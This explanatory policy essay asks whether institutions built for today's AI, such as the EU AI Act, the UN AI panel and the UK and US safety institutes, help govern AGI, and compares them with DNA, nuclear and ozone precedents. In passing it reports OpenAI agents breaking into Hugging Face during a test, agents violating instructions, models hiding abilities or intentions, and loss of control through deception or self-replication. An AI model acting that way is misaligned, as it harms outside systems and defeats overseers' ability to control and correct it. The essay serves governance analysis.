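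The side opposing data centre development won 40 of 41 local ballot contests across 10 states, according to Mills. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed development and rejected 13 that would have supported it. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposed review requirement. Ohio held 21 of the 41 contests, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026), so the results are better evidence about Ohio than about the country.

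Citizens, rather than officials, started more than half of the measures, according to Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026). WVXU's *Here's how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026) describes how lawyers and other residents helped more than a dozen Ohio communities write theirs. One group is now collecting signatures to ban large data centres in the state constitution. These people have learned how to draft a rule, campaign for it and win, and they could use those skills again.

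The measures they won have little to do with how models behave. The most common one limited a data centre's electricity demand, typically to 25 megawatts, according to the National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot*. That limit would still allow a dangerous amount of computing by the standards of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. A data centre with 10,000 chips could reach the bill's threshold in about a month, and it would use only 14 megawatts if each chip needed 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment. The largest developers want far more than 25 megawatts, but they can build elsewhere.

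Most opponents also had other concerns. In an August survey of 1,000 American adults, 65% opposed building data centres in their own communities. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* gives the reasons people offered in their own words. Environmental damage came first at 28%, followed by quality of life at 15%, while 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI or its industry and 10% mentioned utility costs. Landes therefore warns against treating a vote about permits and costs as a vote to ban superintelligence.

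Landes may separate opposition to data centres from distrust of AI a little too sharply. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that voters who thought AI did more harm than good opposed local data centres, while those who expected AI to help society were more open to them. Many people may object to a data centre because of their electricity bills and also distrust the AI it runs. A coalition could draw on both concerns, but someone would have to turn the distrust into a policy.

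### Did AI decide the election?

Democrats won both houses of Congress, and some of them had campaigned hard against data centres. Poll results seem to conflict on how much the issue mattered to voters. In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*. But Brent Buchanan, a Republican pollster, told a Newsweek event that only 1% of people in his firm's polling said AI drove their vote, which put it last among the options.

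Both could be right, because the questions differ. Someone can call half a dozen issues major and still vote because of food prices. CBS News (2026) concluded from its exit polls that the election was clearly a referendum on Trump, with economic frustration as an important cause. In the August survey, people who opposed data centres were more likely to plan to vote for Democrats, even after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and demographics. This is consistent with the issue winning votes, but people who already preferred Democrats may instead have adopted their candidates' view of data centres.

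So the new majority does not owe its seats mainly to AI, and its members could drop the subject without most voters punishing them. But they would be ignoring a widespread wish for a crackdown. Buchanan also found that AI companies and data centres ranked alongside health insurers and drug companies among the industries people said Democrats should crack down on.

### Support for rules on advanced AI

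Public support for controlling AI was broad before anyone voted. The AP-NORC Center, a polling organization, interviewed 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September. About eight in ten, including similar shares of Democrats and Republicans, thought the government should prioritize keeping AI under human control (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). In the same poll, 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly.

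The poll came before the election, so the local votes can't have produced this support, although months of campaigning over data centres may have contributed to it. The breach of Hugging Face may have too. Wanting human control also doesn't commit anyone to a particular law. Some people may have meant that a manager should review dismissals, and others that nobody should build superintelligence.

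The poll's findings on legitimacy are less encouraging. On AI, 23% trusted the Democrats more and 21% the Republicans, but 39% thought neither party could do a good job. A new AI agency might benefit if people saw it as independent of both parties. But they might distrust it too, because politicians would appoint its leaders.

In a later poll, from October, 73% of Americans saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, including majorities in every partisan group, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Fewer saw a high risk of many jobs being lost (65%) or of human extinction (33%). A coalition might therefore begin with rules against hacking, which could attract people who don't believe that AI could kill everyone. Such rules would also help against an escaped model, which makes them a good subject for the kind of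 agreement that Stix and Maas recommend.

Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, responded to the election by demanding the main measures in the Sanders and Casar bill, but Landes notes that some Democrats may not support its prison sentences. Wiblin thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster, a tactic for blocking a vote, but he sees no majority large enough to override Trump's veto of strong rules.

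He is more hopeful about smaller measures. Very large majorities may support protecting whistleblowers and requiring companies to report incidents to Congress, and the new majority can hold hearings without the president's permission. It could also fund federal AI oversight through a spending bill that Trump would find hard to veto. Several of these measures resemble those Winter and Bullock recommend. American politics in 2026 therefore seems readier to support building capacity than restricting development.

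Wiblin also disagrees with the sequencing argument about where political support comes from. He thinks the Hugging Face breach and the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned that AI could kill everyone, did the most to persuade Congress to act. As a campaigner on advanced AI, he may overrate events that fit his concerns. But the shutdown bill's sponsors cited the breach, and there is no comparable sign yet that the data centre votes changed a law on frontier models.

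Nick Penniman, founder of the political reform group Issue One, said at the Newsweek event that he understood the idea of starting with children's safety, but that there was too little time to regulate AI one issue at a time. He wants product-liability rules and a federal agency that can evaluate AI systems before deployment. At the same event, Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, said existing liability law could deal with some specific harms but would be inadequate for existential risk.

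Wiblin expects the next serious incident to change what Congress will accept, perhaps within days. He thinks the public would then be angry, and legislators who knew little about AI would make many of the decisions. He therefore wants experts to draft good laws now, while they have time to think. His view is close to the premise that governments could not build the same assets as well later, but he would use the time to prepare directly for advanced AI.

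## Have institutions built for today's AI taken on AGI?

Governments have prepared for advanced AI in different ways. The EU drafted a law on the uses of AI and extended it to the most capable models before passing it. The United Nations set up a scientific panel on AI in general, whose members had to decide how much to say about systems that escape control. Britain and the United States created bodies to study advanced models without first regulating hiring software. If the sequencing argument is right, starting with ordinary AI should have given the EU and the UN an advantage over the British and American bodies.

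### A European law about uses

The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the EU AI Act sorted AI systems by purpose. It would ban a few uses, such as social scoring by public authorities, and impose strict duties on "high-risk" ones, including screening job applicants and deciding who gets a loan. The maker of a hiring tool would have to check its training data for bias, keep technical records and design the tool so that a person could oversee it. Most other AI systems would carry few duties or none.

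This left out companies that trained a model without a specific use in mind. A firm that turned such a model into a hiring tool would have to comply, but the model's developer, which knew far more about how it worked, would not. National governments started to fill this gap in 2022, and the release of ChatGPT that November made it harder to ignore. The European Parliament proposed its own duties for developers in June 2023. France, Germany and Italy then tried to replace binding rules with codes of conduct, partly to protect European start-ups. Negotiators reached a compromise that December, and the Act entered into force in August 2024.

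The compromise added rules for models to a law based on how AI is used. Every developer of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", roughly those so capable that their failures could spread through society and the many products that depend on them. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses this risk. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, and it can change the threshold without a new law. An AGI would almost certainly meet the definition of systemic risk, although the definition does not refer to AGI.

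### What the Act covers on loss of control

Developers of models with systemic risk must test them, including by attacking them, and assess and reduce the risks they find. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the Commission's list of large-scale harms these developers must address includes loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, threats to fundamental rights, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents.

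A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 details the Act's requirements, and companies can use it to show that they comply. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed it. The code describes loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and it lists deception and self-replication among the possible causes. A company that follows the code must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, whether or not anyone was hurt, while the corresponding duty in California's SB 53 is narrower.

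The EU still has no system of advance approval. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the compute threshold, or of learning that a model will reach it, but can continue training without waiting for an answer.

The duties may also not apply to tests inside a laboratory. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. The Commission could reply that the Act expressly requires developers to address systemic risks from development, and that a break-in at another company is more than internal research. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers contest the Act's reach.

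This uncertainty arises partly because the law's drafters borrowed heavily from EU product-safety rules, under which a manufacturer's duties centre on the moment it puts a product on sale. That works well for toys and lifts, which can't hurt the public before they leave the factory.

### How the order reversed

The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk uses such as recruitment were due to begin on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect and postponed them to 2 December 2027. According to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the duties for AI inside products such as medical devices and toys begin on 2 August 2028. The timetable for general-purpose models did not change. Their rules had applied since August 2025, and on 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to fine those who broke them.

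The Act's drafters designed it around uses such as hiring, but it now places duties on the developer of GPT-6 Astra, while the high-risk duties meant to prevent biased screening by hiring tools have yet to take effect. Those duties won't cover a hiring tool put on the market before December 2027 unless the company significantly changes the tool's design afterwards. Rejected applicants in Europe can still rely on older laws against discrimination and on data protection, and the Act's bans, including one on emotion recognition at work, have applied since February 2025.

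The Legal 500 says that the Omnibus gives two reasons for the delay: technical standards were late, and so were the national authorities that would enforce them. These are practical problems, and they don't show that legislators had come to see advanced models as more urgent. High-risk AI ranges from exam marking to border control, and each of the 27 member states needs officials to supervise it. Only a few companies train models with systemic risk, a single office in Brussels supervises them, and the code of practice could substitute for missing standards. The delay therefore supports the claim that a regulator can concentrate on a few developers more easily than on all the users of AI.

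Bans on particular uses can move quickly too, because officials don't need a technical standard for a product that nobody may make. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into the social network X after sexualized fake images made with its Grok tool appeared there. By the end of July the Omnibus had added a ban on AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that the ban took effect on 2 December, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

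The EU's high-risk rules on hiring tools have never applied, so officials could not have learned how to supervise OpenAI by enforcing them. But because the EU had started early, it already had a bill under negotiation when ChatGPT appeared, and legislators could add a chapter to a text they had worked on for more than a year and a half. The US Congress had no comparable bill and was still debating frontier rules in December 2026. The comparison is imperfect evidence on the sequencing argument, because the EU regulates technology companies more readily in general. It does suggest that a law on today's AI is a convenient place to put rules for advanced AI, and that legislators can add them before anyone has enforced the rest.

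Some responsibilities have moved in the opposite direction, with a supervisor of advanced models taking on a good deal of near-term AI. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, also oversees AI systems whose maker built the underlying model, as well as AI in the largest online platforms and search engines.

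### What the Commission has done with its powers

The AI Office can demand documents, test models itself, order corrections and impose fines, but so far it has mostly asked questions. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with €40 billion in turnover could be fined up to €1.2 billion.

The office sent its first binding requests in late August, its first month of enforcement, and already had to divide its time between dangerous models and copyright. Some requests went to developers of the most advanced models and concerned security, outside testing and how the companies monitor models after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data.

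In September a European Commission spokesman said it was high time for developers to get their most advanced models under control. Etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission was building secure facilities to test models without relying on what developers told it. The Commission can also restrict a model, withdraw it or recall it in extreme cases. Those powers would be effective against a dangerous product but would do much less about a model that a company was still testing in California, because there would be nothing on the European market to recall.

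The AI Office was still questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents in November, although press reports in October had suggested that a formal case had begun. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called the incidents the first test of enforcement, and Constantin, relaying Euronews, wrote that the office was investigating both companies. A few weeks later, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that investigations were possible, but that the office was still analysing the companies' first answers and had sent both further questions on 6 November.

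OpenAI and Anthropic had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but Virkkunen said the further questions were necessary because the Commission didn't know how many there had been in total or which had happened in Europe. It had learned of some from the press. She added that the companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing.

A developer can't report an agent's break-in if it hasn't noticed it, which is a serious weakness in any reporting duty. An employer can look up which applicants its software rejected, so a regulator who asks for those records will usually get them. Practice in reading companies' reports will therefore help the Commission less with agents than with hiring tools, unless the Commission also makes developers monitor their agents closely, including during tests.

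The office does seem to be following the problems that people associate with AGI. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes a meeting on 16 November at which the office briefed the Act's advisory forum on incidents and on the automation of AI research, which could lead to self-improving systems. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who chairs the Act's scientific panel, also attended. The panel's independent experts can alert the office to systemic risks. Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in 2019 that people worried about near-term and long-term AI should work together.

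### Bengio's account of the UN panel

The UN General Assembly created its scientific panel on AI in 2025. Its 40 members come from every region, and its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, who previously served on the Council of Presidents' AGI panel, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines. The panel assesses evidence about AI in general. It is not allowed to cover military uses, and it makes no recommendations.

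In May 2026, Jerome Glenn relayed Bengio's account of the panel's work in slides for the Council of Presidents. The account is second-hand, and Glenn was campaigning for the panel to do more on AGI. According to Glenn, Bengio regretted that the panel had no working group on AGI, although one group was looking at misalignment (AI that pursues goals its makers didn't intend) and related safety problems. Most members were much more worried about current harms, inequality, human rights and the concentration of power. Some, including ordinary academics as well as members with ties to industry, resisted anything they considered hypothetical. Bengio reportedly expected the panel's report to mention deception by AI but not loss of control, though he thought deception could plausibly lead to it.

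If that account of his expectations is accurate, he was too pessimistic. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI*, published on 1 July 2026, discusses loss of control several times. The panel wrote that the risk of losing control of AI agents "grows significantly" as people give them more freedom to act, and that existing oversight can't adequately deal with models that hide their abilities or intentions. It also warned that using AI to write the code for new AI could make loss of control more likely.

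The panel mentioned AGI only once, in passing, in a sentence about how the meaning of "AI" has changed. So Bengio was right about the working group, and the panel discussed the subject under another name. Members who would not discuss a hypothetical AGI could accept evidence about agents that had already violated their instructions. This is close to an incompletely theorized agreement, because they could agree that people might lose control of AI without settling whether AGI was coming.

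It isn't clear what changed between May and July. Members may have given way as the evidence accumulated, Bengio may have persuaded them, or Glenn's slide may have overstated their resistance. According to a United Nations transcript of the launch briefing, Ressa said that the most contested findings had needed the most evidence and negotiation, and she called the result "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". That process makes the passages on loss of control more persuasive than the same words from the Council of Presidents' AGI panel would be. The UN panel had members from China, Russia, India and the United States, and many members had spent their careers on subjects such as health or language.

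### What the panel wrote about existing institutions

The panel's report partly supports both sides of the sequencing debate. In its section on agents, the panel wrote that institutions built to oversee static models and software with a person in the loop do not fit systems that act in the world on their own. Elsewhere it concluded, "Most instruments needed already exist; the open question is how to apply them."

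These statements are compatible if "instruments" means general methods such as audits, incident reports and liability. Regulators know how to require an independent audit, and the panel pointed to the drug and aviation industries as models. But nobody yet has a reliable way to audit a model that can recognize a test and behave differently during it. Governments can borrow the legal form from ordinary regulation, but they will still have to develop the technical content.

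Other findings weaken the idea that practice on simple systems is good preparation. The panel found that where mistakes have serious consequences, AI built for one task is easier to govern. A program that diagnoses a disease fits into existing medical regulation more easily than a general chatbot that people consult about their health. Officials who become good at approving diagnostic software may therefore have learned the easier part of the job. The panel also reported that most governments in advanced economies lack the technical staff to understand rapid changes in AI, so decades of regulating medicines, cars and personal data have evidently not produced those specialists.

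The panel's working methods limit how much it could help in an emergency. It wrote its preliminary report in about a month and a half, which is fast for an international body, but its first full report isn't due until 2027, according to a United Nations press release (2026). The panel cited a study in which the length of certain software tasks that AI could complete was doubling every four to seven months. At that rate, AI could complete tasks three to eight times as long after a year. The panel can publish shorter briefs in the meantime, but the subjects it listed for them in July included child safety and the environment, not loss of control.

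At the briefing, a journalist asked why the panel had not recommended an international body to examine models before release. Bengio replied that making recommendations wasn't the panel's job. He later explained that doing so would politicize its work and make its evidence less trustworthy. Decisions belonged to governments, which were to meet in Geneva the following week.

### The Geneva dialogue

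Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US China divide* notes that the General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance by the same resolution as the panel. Delegations from 163 countries attended the first meeting on 6 and 7 July. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* lists closing the gaps between countries, building capacity, protecting human rights and children, and cooperating across borders as recurring themes, but not loss of control.

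Safety was one of the four subjects for discussion. ITU's *Global Dialogue addresses AI risks and disparities* reports that speakers wanted safeguards, human oversight and accountability throughout a system's life, and that Costa Rica's technology minister called for shared standards to connect different national approaches. These calls created no duties for developers. UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reports that the co-chairs recorded four areas of "emerging convergence", beginning with AI's promise for development and the unequal distribution of computing power, data and skills.

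These priorities are reasonable for the countries that hold them. Most have no company that could build AGI, and a government whose citizens lack internet access has more immediate problems than a model escaping its developer's control in California. The delegates also met before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. But their priorities show that when a body for AI in general takes up AGI, the subject has to compete for time, and the participants who care most about it may be a small minority. The panel made loss of control a scientifically respectable concern, but the governments it was writing for then spent most of their time on other things. They will meet again in New York in May 2027.

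### Bodies that started with advanced models

Britain instead created a new body. In April 2023 the government announced a taskforce on the most capable models, with £100 million in initial funding, and that November it became the AI Safety Institute. Britain already had data protection and equality regulators whose work covered software used in hiring, but the government built the institute separately from them, recruiting researchers from universities and AI companies. By 2025 the institute had more than 100 technical staff.

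The results were clearest in the spring of 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed governments with its ability to find flaws in software. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that the British institute had tested Mythos directly, while the Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic and still had no access. OpenAI had offered the Commission access to one of its own models, but officials had not yet decided which EU body would use it. The EU had by far the more detailed law, but the Commission's enforcement powers did not begin until August, so it could not yet demand the access that Anthropic had chosen not to give.

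Britain's advantage also depended on that choice. The institute is an analyser, not an investigator, in Stix's terms. It has no legal power to obtain a model, delay its release or order changes, so a company that expected an embarrassing result could stop cooperating. The government has been promising legislation on the most powerful models since 2024 but has not introduced a bill.

The United States took a similar approach with less money. In November 2023 it announced its own AI Safety Institute, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and Congress provided up to $10 million for the institute's first year. The institute has remained much smaller than the British one, and it also relies on voluntary access. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let it examine their models before and after release.

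Both institutes later changed course without a legislative vote. In February 2025 the British government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute, gave it a team on criminal misuse and said it would not work on bias or free speech. The institute continued to study whether models could escape human control. That June the Trump administration renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It told the center to focus on national security risks, evaluate foreign models and help protect American companies from burdensome rules abroad.

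The technical work survived, and people who had prepared for the dangers of advanced models helped protect the users of an ordinary product. In 2025 the center's testers found flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user. The flaws could have let an attacker take control of the computer the agent was working on. OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies to tell the Commerce Department about training runs above 10^26 operations. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025, and sharing models with the government is voluntary under his June 2026 order. A statute would have been harder to remove, though legislators can postpone statutory duties too, as they did with the Omnibus.

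These two institutes are the best evidence against the claim that governments must practise on near-term AI first. Within about two years, Britain had skilled staff and better access to some advanced models than the EU. Parliament or Congress could grant the institutes legal powers by statute at any time, so their lack of powers can't be blamed on having skipped ordinary regulation. The sequencing argument would be stronger if an institute had received such powers and used them badly because it had never enforced anything, but no such case exists yet.

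The institutes can't easily win public legitimacy by hiring experts. They don't handle complaints from the public, and they can't issue orders for courts to review. The EU is slowly gaining experience with both complaints and court review, although much of it will come from enforcing rules on advanced models and on ordinary AI at the same time.

| Case | Useful for governing AGI | Still missing | Verdict on the sequencing argument |
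|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Binding duties on loss of control, with powers to test, fine and recall | Advance approval, and clear authority over tests before release | Partial support. A bill on today's AI gave the EU somewhere to put rules for advanced models, but no practice on high-risk uses came first. |
| UN panel and Geneva dialogue | Agreement among very different experts that loss of control is a real risk | Power to recommend or require anything, and sustained attention from governments | Weak support. The panel took up the problem without the name AGI, but most governments had other priorities. |
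| UK and US institutes | Skilled testers and early access to models | Legal powers, guaranteed access and a secure mandate | Evidence against it for staff and testing. The cases leave open whether legitimacy needs earlier practice. |

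## What do earlier technologies show about starting with the smaller problem?

Institutions for AI are too new to show how well they would handle a much bigger problem than the one they started with. Those for genetic engineering, nuclear energy and the ozone layer are decades old, and each gives supporters of the sequencing argument some encouragement. A committee on laboratory safety went on to review gene therapy, an agency that checked uranium stocks gained powers to look for secret weapons programmes, and a treaty with almost no binding duties led to one that phased out a class of chemicals.

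### From laboratory bacteria to gene therapy

In the early 1970s biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from unrelated species. Some feared that a bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape from a laboratory and spread cancer. In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues to put off the riskiest experiments. That October the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of American medical research, set up an advisory committee on recombinant DNA.

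In February 1975 about 150 people, mostly American scientists, met at Asilomar in California, as Cobb (2025) recounts in *Money and murder*. They proposed resuming research with precautions matched to each experiment's danger, and the NIH issued guidelines along these lines in 1976. The organizers kept the agenda narrow. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, the biologist David Baltimore told the opening session to leave out military uses and the genetic engineering of people. That probably made agreement easier, but it left the most contentious questions for later.

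By 1982 the committee's work was winding down because laboratory research had proved generally safe. It then took on gene therapy, which puts DNA into patients, according to *Governing Heritable Human Genome Editing* (Walters, Cook-Deegan and Adashi, 2021). A researcher had already tried this on two people abroad in 1980, and a presidential commission suggested that the committee review such experiments. In 1984 the NIH appointed a working group of 15 people, including ethicists and lawyers as well as scientists and doctors. The next year the group published a list of points for researchers to address in their proposals. The first approved gene therapy study on a child began in 1990, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Oversight and Review of Clinical Gene Transfer Protocols* (2014).

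This is good evidence that an existing body can take on new work quickly. The committee already had a reputation for reviewing research in public, and it could add new kinds of experts without waiting for Congress. Walters and colleagues say its offer forestalled a new agency that several members of Congress wanted. Walters served on the working group, so he may judge it favorably.

But gene therapy was not clearly a larger problem than the one the committee began with. The original fear was an epidemic, whereas a failed gene therapy mainly harms the patient. After Jesse Gelsinger died in a trial in 1999, investigators found several faults in the oversight of research, and regulators tightened their monitoring. By then the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines, had taken over the approval of trials.

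The NIH committee declined to consider the larger problem of genetic changes that patients would pass on to their children. In 1985, three members of its working group drafted a policy that ruled out such proposals "at present". The policy lasted until the NIH abolished the committee in 2019. Separately, Congress used a 2016 spending law to stop the FDA from considering applications to make heritable changes.

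### Rules that follow public money

Another limit of the NIH guidelines is that they are conditions of federal funding, not regulations. *Innovation in biosafety oversight* explains that an institution that receives federal money for recombinant DNA research must follow them in all such research, even projects it pays for itself. A company that receives no federal money can ignore them.

Most companies followed the rules voluntarily in the 1970s, but competition made compliance harder. In 1977 scientists at the University of California, San Francisco, who were racing to copy the insulin gene, used a piece of bacterial DNA that the NIH had not yet certified. Genentech, a new biotechnology company, avoided the strictest requirements by building an insulin gene from chemicals instead of copying a natural one. This may have been a good result, since an artificial gene was less likely to carry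 an unknown virus.

Several federal bills would have turned the guidelines into law, but none passed, partly because the guidelines seemed to be working. The gap is still there. In May 2025, the White House's executive order *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) gave officials 180 days to propose legislation wherever they lacked authority over dangerous research done without federal funds. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) appeared in July 2026, fifty years after the first guidelines. It bans federal funding for experiments that make germs or toxins more dangerous in certain ways, but according to a footnote, stopping all such research in the United States would take a new statute.

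A similar gap would matter more for AI, because private investors and customers pay for most of the training of the largest models. Conditions on research grants would apply to university laboratories but not to OpenAI. A government could put conditions on the AI it buys, but a developer with enough other customers could refuse them.

The committee's later history also bears on the sequencing argument's premise that institutional assets last. *How Gene Therapy Research Has Evolved and the Future of Oversight* (Finch and Gostin, 2026) reports that the NIH replaced the committee in 2019 with a broader panel on new biotechnologies, which the Trump administration shut down in 2025. The government had kept some form of public review for about fifty years and ended it while gene editing was still advancing.

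### From declared uranium to hidden programmes

Governments first tried to deal with nuclear weapons all at once. In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented a US plan to the United Nations. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity, beginning with uranium mines, and no country could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its own bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and would not surrender its veto. Negotiations stalled, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

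The IAEA, founded in 1957, had a much smaller job. It helped countries use nuclear energy and checked that they did not divert the materials under its supervision to military use. At first it inspected only particular facilities and materials. Its role grew after the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, because countries without nuclear weapons promised to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material.

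In practice, inspectors could usually visit only certain points at sites that a government had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, they discovered that Iraq had been running a secret weapons programme. Some of the work had gone on in buildings next to ones the agency was inspecting, according to *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues, 2010).

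The IAEA began with steps that needed no new treaty. In 1992, for example, it changed when governments had to report the designs of nuclear facilities. According to the IAEA's *Additional Protocol*, the agency could also use satellite images under its existing agreements, but it needed new legal authority to demand information about a country's whole nuclear industry, from mines to waste. About 70 countries helped negotiate a model agreement, which the agency's board approved in May 1997. Where the agreement applies, inspectors can enter any building on a nuclear site and look for traces of nuclear material elsewhere.

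Governments accepted the wider powers partly because negotiators reduced the burden. The IAEA had proposed that countries report both imports and exports of nuclear equipment, with inspectors checking the reports. The final text required reports only on exports, without systematic checks. Each country also decides whether to join. By June 2025, 191 states had IAEA safeguards agreements in force, and 144 of them had accepted the wider powers.

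Even a legal right to inspect is of little use if a government keeps inspectors out. The Hürriyet Daily News article *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that the UN's nuclear agency has had no access to Iran's key nuclear sites since Israel and the United States attacked the country in June 2025. In November 2026 the agency still could not account for about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to nearly the level needed for a bomb.

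### Did the agency need a failure in order to grow?

The nuclear inspection powers of 1997 depended heavily on a failure that was discovered before it led to disaster. The agency had missed Iraq's weapons programme, and inspectors uncovered it only because Iraq lost the war that began with its invasion of Kuwait. Iraq had not yet built a bomb. Rosenthal and colleagues list Iraq's defeat among the reasons the negotiations over these powers succeeded, because it left Iraq unable to influence them.

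They also credit American leadership, consistent work by the agency's staff and worries about North Korea, so the discovery in Iraq was not the only cause. The 1970 expansion is a better precedent for acting early. Governments agreed to wider inspections because they expected nuclear weapons to spread, two decades before anyone learned what the inspectors had missed in Iraq.

Neither expansion gave the agency the job Baruch had in mind. The world's nuclear arsenals grew to more than 60,000 warheads in the 1980s, and the IAEA had no authority to limit them. The five countries the treaty recognizes as nuclear powers can choose which of the 1997 measures to accept, and China and Russia accepted only those relevant to their dealings with countries without nuclear weapons. If an AI agency developed the same way, it might become very good at inspecting minor developers while the most powerful ones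 stayed largely exempt.

The failure of Baruch's plan doesn't show that a narrower agency was the only realistic choice. The plan asked the Soviet Union to accept inspection while the United States still had the only atomic bombs. A comprehensive plan with a fairer order of concessions might also have failed, but nobody tried one.

### The ozone treaties

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that protects people from ultraviolet light. In March 1985 governments adopted the Vienna Convention, which committed them to cooperate on research and share information but did not limit any chemical. Two months later British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 required industrial countries to halve their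 production and use of the main CFCs by the end of the century.

Lawyers call this the framework-convention method. It has three steps:

1. Governments agree on a common aim, regular meetings and a procedure for adding rules, but accept few firm duties.
2. They negotiate protocols with specific limits, which bind only the countries that join.
3. They tighten the limits as they learn more.

The Montreal Protocol made its limits unusually easy to tighten. For chemicals already on its list, a large majority of members can speed up the reductions for everyone without another round of ratification. By 1992, members had gone from planning to halve CFC production to agreeing to end nearly all of it in industrial countries by 1996. Every UN member has since joined, and scientists expect the ozone layer to recover by about 2040 over most of the world and by the 2060s over Antarctica.

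Several conditions helped the Montreal Protocol succeed. Few companies made CFCs, and the American company DuPont made about a quarter of the world's supply. Those companies could develop substitutes and profit from selling them. Scientists could measure the loss of ozone, although they were still arguing about its cause over Antarctica when governments signed the protocol. Members also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, and gave poorer countries more time to comply and, later, money.

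Governments used the same method for climate change, with much worse results. They adopted a framework convention in 1992 and the Kyoto Protocol in 1997, which the United States never ratified. Since 1990, carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have risen by more than half. Fossil fuels have far more producers and users than CFCs did, and replacing them costs much more. These differences therefore seem to matter more than the method.

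The Vienna Convention is also a poor precedent for the sequencing argument, because governments began with weak duties on the problem that worried them most instead of practising on an easier kind of pollution first. Copying it would mean negotiating a treaty on AGI now, with few firm duties at the start. The UN convention that the Council of Presidents' panel proposed could begin that way.

### How much do these cases resemble AGI?

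| Case | Time available | Could people recover from failure? | Actors to control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | 16 years from Berg's letter to the first approved gene therapy study on a child | Regulators could learn from a death in a trial. An engineered epidemic might have been much worse. | A small research field that relied on public money, then companies too |
| Nuclear technology | 40 years from the IAEA's founding to its wider powers | Yes, for the missed programme in Iraq. Not fully, for a large nuclear war. | A few governments at first, with materials that are hard to make |
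| Ozone | 13 years from the first warning to the Montreal Protocol | Yes, but over decades | A small number of chemical companies |
| AGI | Unknown, and perhaps only two or three years | Yes, for the break-ins of 2026. Nobody knows about a permanent loss of control. | A few leading developers, probably more later |

Earlier technologies resemble AI least in how much time governments had to act. After the discovery in Iraq, the IAEA's members took about six years to agree on new powers for the agency. If the length of software tasks that AI can complete kept doubling every seven months, the slower of the rates the UN panel cited, it would grow more than a thousandfold in six years. The trend may not last that long, but an agency that needed six years to correct a mistake would be taking a serious risk. Even a delay of two and a half years, the time between the Vienna Convention and the Montreal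 Protocol, would last from now into 2029, the later of the dates Demis Hassabis has given for AGI.

AGI looks more like ozone than like climate change in the number of actors involved, since only a few companies can train the most capable models. But a thief who stole a model's weights could copy the model over the internet, which nobody can do with a CFC factory or a uranium enrichment plant. A developer might accept a ban on AGI if more limited AI tools were an almost equally profitable substitute, but companies that expect AGI to do most human work have little reason to believe they would be. And the United States, which led the push for strong controls at Montreal, opposes global controls on AI.

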